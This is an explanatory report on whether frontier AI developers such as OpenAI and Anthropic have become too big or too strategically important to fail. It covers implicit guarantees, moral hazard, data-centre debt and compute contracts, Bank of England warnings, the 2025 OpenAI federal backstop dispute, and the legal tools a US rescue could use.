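# Are frontier AI developers too strategically important to restrain or let fail?

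## How a state guarantee changes what a firm does

A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much harm that people expect the state to prevent it. Economists developed the idea mainly for banks, but since 2025 politicians, journalists and academics have applied it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do so partly because of the money involved. Axios, in *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025), reported that OpenAI had promised to spend more than $1 trillion and was so central to the AI economy that its troubles could put other companies and investors at risk. The US senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, put investment in AI this year at nearly $1 trillion, wrote that opaque debt finances much of it, and likened the situation to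 the housing market before the bank rescues of 2008. The other reason is the developers' strategic importance. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, compares OpenAI with the East India Company, which Britain propped up in the 1770s because the empire would have lost trade and administrative capacity as well as money if the company had collapsed.

Critics of the comparison with banks point to leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its owners' own money. A November 2025 commentary quoted by Mind Matters put the ratio in 2008 at 10 or more for commercial banks and 30 to 40 for investment banks. At 40 to 1, a 2.5% fall in asset values is enough to bankrupt a firm. Most big technology companies had little or no leverage, the commentary said, and could survive a default by OpenAI. TechStory quotes Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advises OpenAI part-time, making the same point: "they're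 not banks". Schiff's account, a year later, is less comforting because the large companies now borrow for data centres they used to pay for out of profits.

Leverage is also just one reason a government might rescue a firm. The IMF (2014) prefers the phrase "too important to fail" because a bank's importance depends not only on its size but also on its connections to other firms, the difficulty of winding it up, and the lack of substitutes for its services. An AI developer with no debt could still be hard for an army or a ministry to replace.

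An *implicit guarantee* is a rescue that lenders, owners or managers count on even though no law promises it. This expectation can change how a firm behaves for years without the state spending anything. The firm may take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, which is called *moral hazard*. An implicit guarantee and moral hazard can each exist without the other. For example, a bank whose lenders count on a rescue may still take few risks if its supervisors are strict.

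The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem in the state-owned firms of socialist economies. Many of them lost money year after year, and the authorities covered the losses with subsidies, tax relief and easy credit. Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. A firm that expects someone to cover its losses has less reason to avoid them, and its managers may gain more from bargaining with officials than from cutting costs. This can happen even if a firm has no lenders, so it is relevant to companies funded largely by investors.

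### Protection of lenders, of owners, and from regulation

People use "bailout" for arrangements that have little in common. In a rescue of lenders, the state pays the firm's debts while the shareholders lose everything. *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2026) models this kind of rescue for US banks. When a bank defaults in the model, its shares become worthless, and with some probability the government repays its bondholders in full. In a rescue of the firm and its owners, the state puts in capital, guarantees the value of assets or places orders that keep the company in business, and the shareholders keep something they would otherwise have lost.

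Protection from regulation costs the treasury nothing. It usually takes the form of *regulatory forbearance*, in which a regulator or government chooses not to use powers it has, or not to seek powers it would otherwise want. Companies can ask for forbearance on strategic grounds. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites talking points that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, prepared for Senate testimony in 2018. In them, he presented US technology companies as a key national asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese rivals.

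Forbearance is easy to mistake for *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. An agency that delays a penalty because the army has no other supplier is making a judgement about the public interest, perhaps a poor one. If it delays the same penalty because its officials hope for jobs at the company, it has been captured. The delay looks the same from outside in both cases, so leniency alone is weak evidence of capture.

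A government can grant some of these protections without the others. It could let a developer's shareholders lose everything and still repay the lenders behind its data centres. It could also refuse to spend any money on the company but decline to enforce a safety law against it. A pledge of "no taxpayer money" would not rule this out, and the extra risk would fall on members of the public who never lent the company anything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that charity hazard, in which people take less care because they expect government aid after a disaster, can arise even when the expected aid is not a bailout of an insolvent firm.

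### What a guarantee does to the price of borrowing

Lenders know that some borrowers will default, and they ask for extra interest to cover the loss. Let *p* be the chance that the firm defaults within a year, *L* the share of the loan that lenders lose if nobody steps in, and *g* the chance they give to a rescue that repays them in full. Then, roughly,

extra interest ≈ (1 − *g*) × *p* × *L*.

Falasconi uses the same product for a one-year horizon and small spreads. In that version, *p* is a market probability, which includes the compensation investors want for bearing risk, so it is not a plain forecast of how often firms fail.

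Suppose a firm has a 10% annual chance of default, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it defaulted. If they expect no rescue, they ask for 6 percentage points of extra interest. If they see a 50% chance of rescue, they ask for 3. On $10 billion of debt, the firm saves $300 million in every year that it does not fail.

A guarantee makes debt cheaper, and the formula implies that it also reduces how much more lenders charge when the firm takes on more risk. This second effect is probably more important for risk-taking. Suppose the firm does something reckless and its chance of default doubles to 20%. If lenders expect no rescue, its extra interest rises by 6 points. At *g* = 50% it rises by 3 points, and at *g* = 90% by 0.6.

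Bank bonds behaved much like this for a long time. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2015), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, studied US bonds traded between 1990 and 2012 and found that interest spreads responded to risk at most financial institutions but not at the largest. The IMF estimated that in 2013 the expectation of support still saved the most important banks at least 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the United States and 60 to 90 in the euro area. These savings are much smaller than in the worked example, mainly because investors rarely think a large bank has a one-in-ten chance of default. Across all the liabilities of the biggest US banks, the savings still came to some $15–70 billion in 2011–12.

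Expectations of rescue can also fall. Falasconi separates them from expectations of default by comparing the prices of options on a bank's shares, which reveal the chance of default, with the prices of insurance contracts on its bonds, which reflect both that chance and lenders' expected loss. On these estimates, the perceived chance of rescue for US banks fell from about 94% before 2008 to 75% after the 2010 reforms. The banks' leverage, or reliance on debt, then fell by 3 percentage points, and the model attributes about half of that to weaker expectations of rescue. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) likewise finds that, after controlling for insolvency risk, the largest US banks came to pay roughly 170% more for wholesale debt.

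Acharya and colleagues looked for the same pattern among non-financial companies and did not find it. Bonds of very large industrial firms were as sensitive to risk as those of smaller ones, so size alone did not persuade lenders that the state stood behind a company. This makes it harder to apply the findings about financial firms to AI developers. Anyone who says that an AI developer already borrows on the government's credit needs evidence from that developer's own debts.

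### What a guarantee does to the choice of project

Cheap debt matters partly because it changes a firm's plans, and Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why. Their explanation starts with the owners of an indebted firm, who keep any gains above what it owes but can lose only what they put in. The paper compares this to playing poker with borrowed money and only a tiny stake of one's own.

Suppose a firm owes 100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one is certain to return 110, which gives the lenders 100 and the owners 10. The risky one is equally likely to return 160 or 40. If it succeeds, the lenders get 100 and the owners get 60. If it fails, the lenders get 40 and the owners get nothing. On average, the lenders get 70 and the owners get 30. The owners therefore prefer the risky project because it gains them 20 on average, even though it costs the lenders 30 and lowers the average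 total return from 110 to 100.

Jensen and Meckling describe two ways lenders who anticipate this can protect themselves. They can charge interest from the start that reflects the risky project, or they can write conditions into the loan, for example on dividends and further borrowing, and monitor the firm. Either way, the owners bear the cost, which gives them their own reason to accept audits and limits. A guarantee weakens both defences because lenders who expect the state to repay them have, as the IMF notes, little incentive to monitor the firm or punish excessive risk.

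To see how much of a guarantee it takes to change what a firm does, suppose the lenders put up 100, want 100 back on average, and know that the firm will choose the risky project. They then set the promised repayment according to how likely they think a rescue is.

| Believed chance of rescue | Repayment that lenders demand | Owners' expected gain from the risky project | State's expected payout |
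|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 140 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 100% | 100 | 30 | 30 |

The safe project always gives the owners 10. If no rescue were expected, they would choose it, provided they could convince the lenders that they meant to. Once the believed chance of rescue passes 20%, the risky project pays them more, even though the lenders have priced the risk correctly. The risky project is expected to return only the 100 that the lenders put in, so the owners' expected gain from it comes from the taxpayer and equals the state's expected payout in every row.

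The owners in this example get nothing when the project fails, whether or not the state steps in. Wiping out shareholders is a sensible condition of a rescue, but it does not by itself remove the temptation to gamble, because shareholders have already received the subsidy through cheaper debt. The example leaves out the restraint that comes from future profits. Owners of a company that could earn profits for decades have a good deal to lose by gambling with it, and the temptation grows as the value of those profits shrinks.

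### Why "no bailouts" is hard to believe

The obvious remedy is to announce that no rescue will come. Schiff asks congressional majorities to say, "We won't bail them out." In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for bailouts. The difficulty is *time inconsistency*, which means that a promise may be sensible to make but no longer in the promiser's interest to keep when the time comes.

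In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) illustrate the problem with a flood plain. The best outcome for society is that nobody builds houses there. If people believed that the government would never build dams and levees, nobody would live there. But once the houses stand, protecting them is worth the expense. People know this in advance, so they build the houses, and the army engineers then build the dams. Each government does the best it can given the houses already there, but nothing makes it consider how the expectation of its help influenced the people who built them. Kydland and Prescott insist that short-sightedness is not the cause of the problem.

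A failing company puts the state in the same position. The company has already taken its risks, and the state has to compare the cost of a rescue with the cost of a collapse. If a rescue costs $20 billion and a collapse would do $100 billion of damage, an earlier promise not to intervene changes neither number. Before the financial crisis, governments instead avoided saying whether they would rescue banks, a policy known as "constructive ambiguity", but the IMF observes that investors still paid a premium for large banks' bonds.

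A promise not to rescue a firm becomes believable when somebody acts in advance to reduce the damage its collapse would do or to make a rescue harder. A collapse does less damage if customers have a second supplier, or if there is a resolution plan for winding up the firm while keeping its essential services running. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a law against building on the flood plain, which works because the government has nothing to protect if there are no houses there. A statute can make a rescue harder by forbidding it, as with the rule "no flood relief, period" in the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*. But legislators can repeal a statute, and in an emergency they may do so quickly. Schiff's pledge does not bind later Congresses. His other request, that regulators reduce risk and debt before a crisis, does more to make the pledge credible.

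Firms can also increase the damage their failure would cause. The IMF warns that banks may grow faster and larger than efficiency justifies in order to collect the subsidy, and that some smaller banks turned out to be "too many to fail" in the financial crisis. The householder on the flood plain similarly relies on neighbours building there too. This may be the closest parallel with AI. Bhardwaj's *If the AI bubble does burst* suggests that the sector as a whole may have become too big to fail. A government could let any one developer fail but still feel bound to act if several failed at about the same time.

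How strongly any of this applies to companies that train AI models, or build aircraft, is a matter for evidence from particular cases. Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. Why did the state need the firm? The answer should include who else could have supplied the same thing, and how soon.
2. What protection did the state give, and at what price? Lenders, owners and managers may have fared quite differently, and the state may have taken shares or imposed conditions in return.
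3. What happened to oversight? Dependence on a firm can lead a government to supervise it more closely as well as to go easy on it.
4. What happened to risk-taking? This is the hardest to answer, because it requires some idea of what the firm would have done without the protection.

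## The debts and contracts behind AI data centres

If a frontier AI developer could not pay its bills, many of the people who lost money would be people who had never lent to it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. Their suppliers borrow to build data centres and buy chips, and count on the rent to repay their lenders. A developer can therefore have modest debts while its suppliers rely on its promised rent to repay very large ones.

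### From a computing contract to the lenders

The chain begins with a contract for computing power, often in a data centre that the supplier has not built yet. Some of these contracts require the developer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts Anthropic has promised three cloud companies: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can end the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

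The supplier has to pay for buildings and chips before the rent arrives, and a signed contract helps it raise the money. It can raise the money in its own name. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, raised $20 billion in November 2026 and declared the contract fully funded, as Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. The supplier can also use a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that buys the assets, holds the debt and collects the rent. The vehicle's lenders have a claim on its assets and income, but usually not on the supplier's other property unless the supplier has guaranteed the debt.

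The lenders at the end of the chain include banks, bond buyers, and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of through a public market. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, which suits insurers and pension funds because they have to make payments far into the future.

### The chips that Anthropic leases

According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financing vehicle bought Google AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes about $35 billion. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt.

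Suppose Anthropic stopped paying rent and the vehicle could sell the chips for only $17.5 billion, half of what it owes. If the lenders shared this in proportion to what they were owed, those with a guarantee would recover $14.5 billion from the chips and claim the other $14.5 billion from Broadcom. Those without one would lose $3 billion. If the lenders without a guarantee were repaid only after the others, they would lose all $6 billion they were owed and Broadcom would pay $11.5 billion. The resale price and the sharing rule are assumptions, but in both cases the guarantee moves most of the loss to a single supplier, and it protects the lenders who hold it only as long as Broadcom can pay.

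Broadcom has also agreed to wait for money from Anthropic itself. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter instead of being paid in cash. After three years, $1 billion of rent covered by notes would become a debt of about $1.31 billion. The rate is 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in what the contract calls a breach period. The two arrangements may cover some of the same chips, so adding the $42 billion to the $29 billion could count some chips twice.

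These rates are some evidence against a strong implicit guarantee, because a creditor who was sure of a federal rescue would have little reason to ask for them. The evidence is imperfect because Broadcom profits from the equipment as well as the interest, so it might accept a lower rate than an outside lender would.

### What the totals include

Published totals for AI spending range from hundreds of billions to several trillion dollars, and they count different things.

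| Who has made the commitments | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, plan | $856 billion | Computing costs shown to investors in July 2026 |
| OpenAI, signed contracts | $730.4 billion | Contracts at face value, including upper limits that OpenAI may never reach |
| Anthropic | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, running to 2045 |
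| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | More than $3 trillion | Data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items |
| The same five companies and SpaceX | Just over $4 trillion | Debt already issued, plus leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities |

The totals overlap because some commitments for the same computing power are counted twice. Anthropic's $895.4 billion includes its commitment to Amazon, and the large technology companies' totals include any chips Amazon orders and buildings it leases to provide that service.

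OpenAI's figures are the least certain. Its compute plan grew from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would use up $278 billion of cash, so the plan depends on investors or lenders supplying more. The total for signed contracts comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) by AIStockWire, a small tracker. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of it and Microsoft for $250 billion. OpenAI has made no public filing of its own, and the cost of cancelling is undisclosed for most of its contracts.

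Anthropic has disclosed much more because it applied to list its shares. The $895.4 billion appears in its filing of November 2, 2026, described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Eight days later the company raised the figure to $900.9 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

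Some of the total is less firm than the rest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion falls under agreements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance. But the total leaves out an estimated $150–175 billion of payments under agreements without a fixed value.

Anthropic could pay the first year's bills from savings. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean. After that, it depends on customers whose commitments are much shorter than its own. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a pessimistic growth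 forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

The $3 trillion figure comes from Bloomberg, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. The Bank of England estimated $4 trillion a month later, and *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) names the six companies included. *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) stresses that the estimate measures obligations that could create exposure, not losses. For example, a company that guarantees a debt pays nothing unless the borrower fails to pay.

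### When suppliers invest in their customers

In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer buys the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker can report $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Those sales may raise its share price and help it borrow. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a large customer.

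Amazon both funds Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, can invest up to $5 billion more, and offers it credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion. Cloud companies can also get money from their own suppliers, as Oracle did for the OpenAI project, according to ServerNews in *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

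Companies have long financed their customers, and the practice does not prove that demand is false. It matters more how much money comes from outside the group of companies financing one another. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 more than covered the $9.9 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure. It is less clear whether sales will keep up with the commitments. The payments due over the following year were slightly larger than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

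### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has grown more concerned about the risks AI poses to the financial system. Its *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected outside finance, mostly debt, to cover about half of this, and warned that a fall in asset prices could then cause losses on loans as well as shares.

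By the following summer the borrowing had sped up. The Bank of England judged in its *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) that the modest amount of existing AI debt had limited the risk so far, but that this was changing fast. The five largest AI-focused technology companies (*hyperscalers*) accounted for 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, at the end of 2025. They accounted for more than 15% of new issues in 2026 up to early May. Among riskier, high-yield bonds, AI companies made up 1% of a leading index but 41% of new issues, excluding those that refinanced old debt.

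The Bank also worried about how long the assets would last. Lenders have mostly financed buildings over more than ten years, but a data centre that cannot support the latest chips may lose its value sooner. The chips themselves have short and uncertain lives. If a tenant stops paying, the collateral may therefore be worth much less than the loan. The Bank acknowledged that the evidence on this is mixed, because current shortages have kept older chips in demand.

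Bank staff modelled a 45% fall in the US stock market over six quarters, along with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the extra interest that companies pay. In the model, UK output fell by 2.2%. More expensive credit caused about half of that fall, and lower share prices caused a little over a third. The Bank concluded that UK banks could withstand such a shock because they had already passed harsher tests. However, staff modelled a repricing of AI companies and did not model how a particular developer's default would affect its suppliers. Government bond markets also kept working in the scenario, and the Bank warned that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure.

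The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. The Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Shortly before the report, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week and then recovered part of it, but the Bank saw only limited effects on other markets.

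EconoTimes reported that lower-rated borrowers with links to AI were paying wider spreads by then, which suggests that lenders still distinguish between strong and weak companies in the sector.

### Would the losses spread?

A bank can fail within days because its depositors can all demand their money at once, and its failure can interrupt payments that other people rely on. An AI developer has no depositors and no role in payments. Its obligations also fall due slowly. Only about 8% of Anthropic's commitments are due in the first year, so suppliers could not suddenly demand the whole sum. The closest thing to a bank run would be customers rushing to a rival or investors refusing to put in more money.

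There is a good case that shareholders and rich companies would absorb most of the losses. Investors have put a great deal of money into the developers through shares or notes that convert into shares, and they would lose it before the wider financial system came under strain. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which can pay its bills from other businesses. Most of the hyperscalers have credit ratings of AA- or above. A cloud company could also rent a failed developer's capacity to another customer. Rich suppliers are better able to bear their exposure to a developer. Bawa (2026), in *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*, observes that a rating agency cut Oracle's rating in July 2026 but not Microsoft's, although the two companies had similar exposure to OpenAI.

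The opposing case starts with the less wealthy suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared developers' largest commitments with the suppliers' annual revenue. The commitments were 9.9 times annual revenue for Oracle, 2,057 times for SB Energy and 3,133 times for Nscale, a data-centre company. Young companies often sign contracts much larger than their sales, but Nscale could not cover the loss of such a customer from its existing income. Even the hyperscalers have less financial room than before, because their investment is using up more of the cash their businesses generate.

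Suppliers also depend on the same few buyers. AIStockWire attributes 89% of the contracts on its list to OpenAI and Anthropic. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the roughly $70 billion investors had been discussing. The gap arose largely because OpenAI excludes sales through cloud partners. CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. One day's prices cannot prove that the report caused the falls, but they are consistent with investors seeing these companies as exposed to the same customer.

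Which case is right probably depends on why the developer failed. If it had lost customers to a rival, the rival would need more computing power and could take over the leases, perhaps at a lower rent. Shareholders would lose heavily, but lenders would lose much less. If customers had decided that AI was not worth its price, every developer would want less capacity at once. Vehicles would have to sell their chips when demand was weakest, and guarantors such as Broadcom would face several claims together.

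In the second situation, suppliers and their lenders might press hardest for a rescue. A government could help them without giving the developer any money, by taking over the developer's leases or guaranteeing the vehicles' debts.

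## Would Washington rescue a failing AI developer? The OpenAI backstop dispute

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for the debt that pays for AI chips. The White House and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea the next day. The dispute has continued for a year because their denials could not settle what the government would do in an emergency. Washington would probably let a single developer fail if its rivals were healthy. It would be much harder for it to refuse help if the whole sector failed at once, and most of the help would then probably go to lenders and suppliers.

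### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had been seeking federal support for months. In March 2025 it wrote to the White House in favour of tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure. In September it called for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

The most detailed request came in an October 27 letter to the White House science office from Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs. Lehane proposed widening a tax credit for chip factories to cover AI servers, data centres and electrical equipment. The credit is worth 35% of the investment, so a $10 billion data centre could earn its owner up to $3.5 billion. The owner is often a supplier such as Oracle, but some of the saving might reach OpenAI as lower rent. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, mainly for manufacturers of scarce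 materials and equipment such as copper and transformers. He justified these requests by citing competition with China, which added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51.

Friar went further in a Wall Street Journal interview on November 5, saying that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips. A backstop is a state commitment to cover losses or debts if private money runs out. Senator Warren (2026) later recounted in a letter to Altman that when the interviewer asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar answered "Exactly". Marcus quotes Friar's justification, that AI is "almost a national strategic asset", in *OpenAI probably can’t make ends meet. That’s where you come in*.

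Warren noted that OpenAI benefited from almost $100 billion that its partners had borrowed to build data centres. A guarantee would save about $1 billion a year for each percentage point it took off the interest rate on that debt.

### The denials and Warren's reply

Friar soon withdrew the word "backstop", saying that it had "muddied the point". On November 6 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout* reported that he did offer to make it easier to get permits and generate power.

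Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that "make bad business decisions", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). A day later, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

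Altman had turned down loan guarantees for OpenAI but left other forms of help open. The company still wanted the wider tax credit, which it called "super different." The two do differ in their risk to the government. A tax credit costs it a known share of each investment, whether or not the company succeeds, while a guarantee costs nothing as long as the borrower pays but could cost the whole debt if the borrower fails. But both leave the company and its lenders with less of their own money at risk.

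In a letter of November 18, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren told Sacks and the head of the science office that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to step in. She asked whether officials had prepared any plan for an "explicit or implicit backstop". Sacks had not replied by January 28, 2026, when Warren wrote to Altman. In this second letter, she pointed out that Altman had not rejected federal guarantees for the AI industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would benefit substantially.

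Warren's evidence for a deliberate strategy is weak, since any company that needs a lot of computing power would sign many of the same contracts. But the government would face the same choice in a crisis whether or not OpenAI had acted deliberately.

### The campaign for a pledge

During 2026, opponents of a rescue tried to get politicians to commit in advance to opposing one. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) urged Congress not to bail out AI companies, and to demand public benefits such as shares in return for any aid it did give. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) warned Democrats in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* not to repeat the bank rescues that had damaged Barack Obama's presidency. The People United, a political group, ran a letter campaign called *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, which asked voters to demand a public pledge from their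 representatives.

On October 28 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, announced a resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial firms exposed to them. The resolution (Casar, 2026) calls for failing AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for executives who took excessive risks to return their gains. The idea also found support on the right, where Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to embrace it.

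Senator Schiff made a similar appeal in November, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Schiff recalled that before 2008 senior officials had also described the subprime mortgage market as contained, and had then asked Congress for a rescue.

### What the government could legally do

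The fastest source of large sums is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend to companies outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed used this power to rescue the insurer AIG in 2008. Congress narrowed the power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed can now use it only with the Treasury secretary's approval and through a programme open to a broad group of borrowers. It cannot lend to insolvent companies or design a programme to save one company from bankruptcy. The Fed's own rules require at least five eligible borrowers.

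These limits rule out an emergency loan to OpenAI alone, but they allow a programme that supports the market for data-centre debt. In 2020, under the narrowed law, the Fed bought corporate bonds and lent against securities backed by other loans, with Treasury money set aside to absorb the first losses. A similar programme for AI debt could protect lenders even if the developer closed.

The Defense Production Act lets the president offer loans, guarantees and purchase commitments to expand production needed for national defence. But the government may not use the act's loan guarantees mainly to prevent a bankruptcy unless the president certifies that the bankruptcy would directly and substantially harm defence production, and notifies Congress at least ten days beforehand. A developer that supplied the armed forces might meet this test if nobody else could do the work. Congress would still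 have to provide the money, and the act's fund has historically been tiny compared with OpenAI's computing contracts.

Energy Department loans finance specific energy projects and require a reasonable prospect of repayment. They could support a power station that sells to a struggling developer but could not pay the developer's staff. Congress would have to widen the chip tax credit first, and the credit would arrive too slowly to stop a sudden collapse. It could still help an unprofitable company, because owners who owe no tax can take the existing credit as cash.

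Government purchases are more flexible. In May 2026 OpenAI asked congressional leaders to address a shortage of "strategic compute", meaning chips and data centres that are under government control and ready to use. Lehane (2026) compared it to the national petroleum reserve and presented it as a security need, and did not ask for help with debts. But in a downturn, such purchases could also help suppliers by using capacity that other customers no longer wanted. A 1958 law also allows agencies to improve a contractor's terms without getting anything in return if the contractor's survival is essential to national defence. However, agencies can spend only what Congress has given them.

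A rescue on the scale of OpenAI's commitments would therefore probably need a new act of Congress. Congress passed one for the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971, guaranteeing $250 million of loans, and the bill passed the Senate by a single vote. In December 2008 a rescue of the carmakers stalled in the Senate, but the Treasury lent to them from a fund that Congress had created for the financial system. Once a large emergency fund exists, a president may be able to use it for companies that Congress did not have in mind.

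### If one developer failed while its rivals thrived

Sacks's argument is strongest here. Albergotti (2025) adds in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that technology companies are essentially groups of talented people, and that a company's failure is useful because it scatters them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft.

A buyer could take over much of the rest in bankruptcy. It could buy the models and keep running them, though buyers other than Microsoft might pay less because Microsoft already has intellectual property rights over OpenAI's models and a stake of roughly 27%. It could keep the profitable customer contracts and leave the expensive leases behind, but transferring federal contracts generally requires the government's consent. It could not force the staff to join, so it would have to make them better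 offers than rivals did.

Shareholders, employees with shares and heavily exposed suppliers would all want a rescue. Leicht adds foreign governments that rely on OpenAI for software and infrastructure. But these groups have less political weight than the carmakers had in 2008, when many of the threatened jobs were in Michigan, a state that matters in presidential elections. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California.

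Sacks and Albergotti focus on a developer's products, while much of Warren's and Leicht's case depends on its spending. If OpenAI failed, customers could switch to Anthropic or Google, and one of those rivals could probably take over Oracle's data centres. Agencies might pay to keep a model running for a few months while they moved to another, which would cost far less than taking on the company's debts.

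This could go wrong if one company's failure made investors lose confidence in the whole industry. Leicht doubts the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse, because so many deals depend on the company and the public sees it as almost synonymous with AI.

### If the whole sector fell

Substitutes for a failing developer are little help if they are all in trouble too. Ramzanali distinguishes a bust confined mostly to the technology industry, as in 2000, from an economy-wide crash in which creditors' losses make them cut lending to everyone else. In the first case, large technology companies stop building, and some of their smaller suppliers go bankrupt. In the second, insurers and investment funds may fail as well.

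Ramzanali cites an estimate that a stock market fall like the dot-com bust could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. West (2026), co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Senate that a $1 trillion fall in share prices could reduce consumer spending by roughly $35 billion. At that rate, a $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by about $700 billion, though the relationship might not hold for so large a shock. Pension savers, insurers and builders would then want help alongside the AI companies, and any president hoping to avoid a recession would want to provide it.

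Leicht gives two reasons why the government might still refuse a bailout. Much of the planned spending is for data centres and chips that nobody has built yet, and the existing ones could serve other users. A bust would also weaken the claim that AI is vital to the country, since the companies would have missed their own revenue forecasts.

The first point is right about buildings and equipment, but lenders would still lose money, and fear of what such losses would do to credit drove much of the 2008 rescue. The second is less persuasive. A company can make a useful product and still have borrowed too much to build it, so agencies might depend on AI models just as heavily after a crash. Albergotti quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks public money is the "natural endpoint" of treating the race with China as existential.

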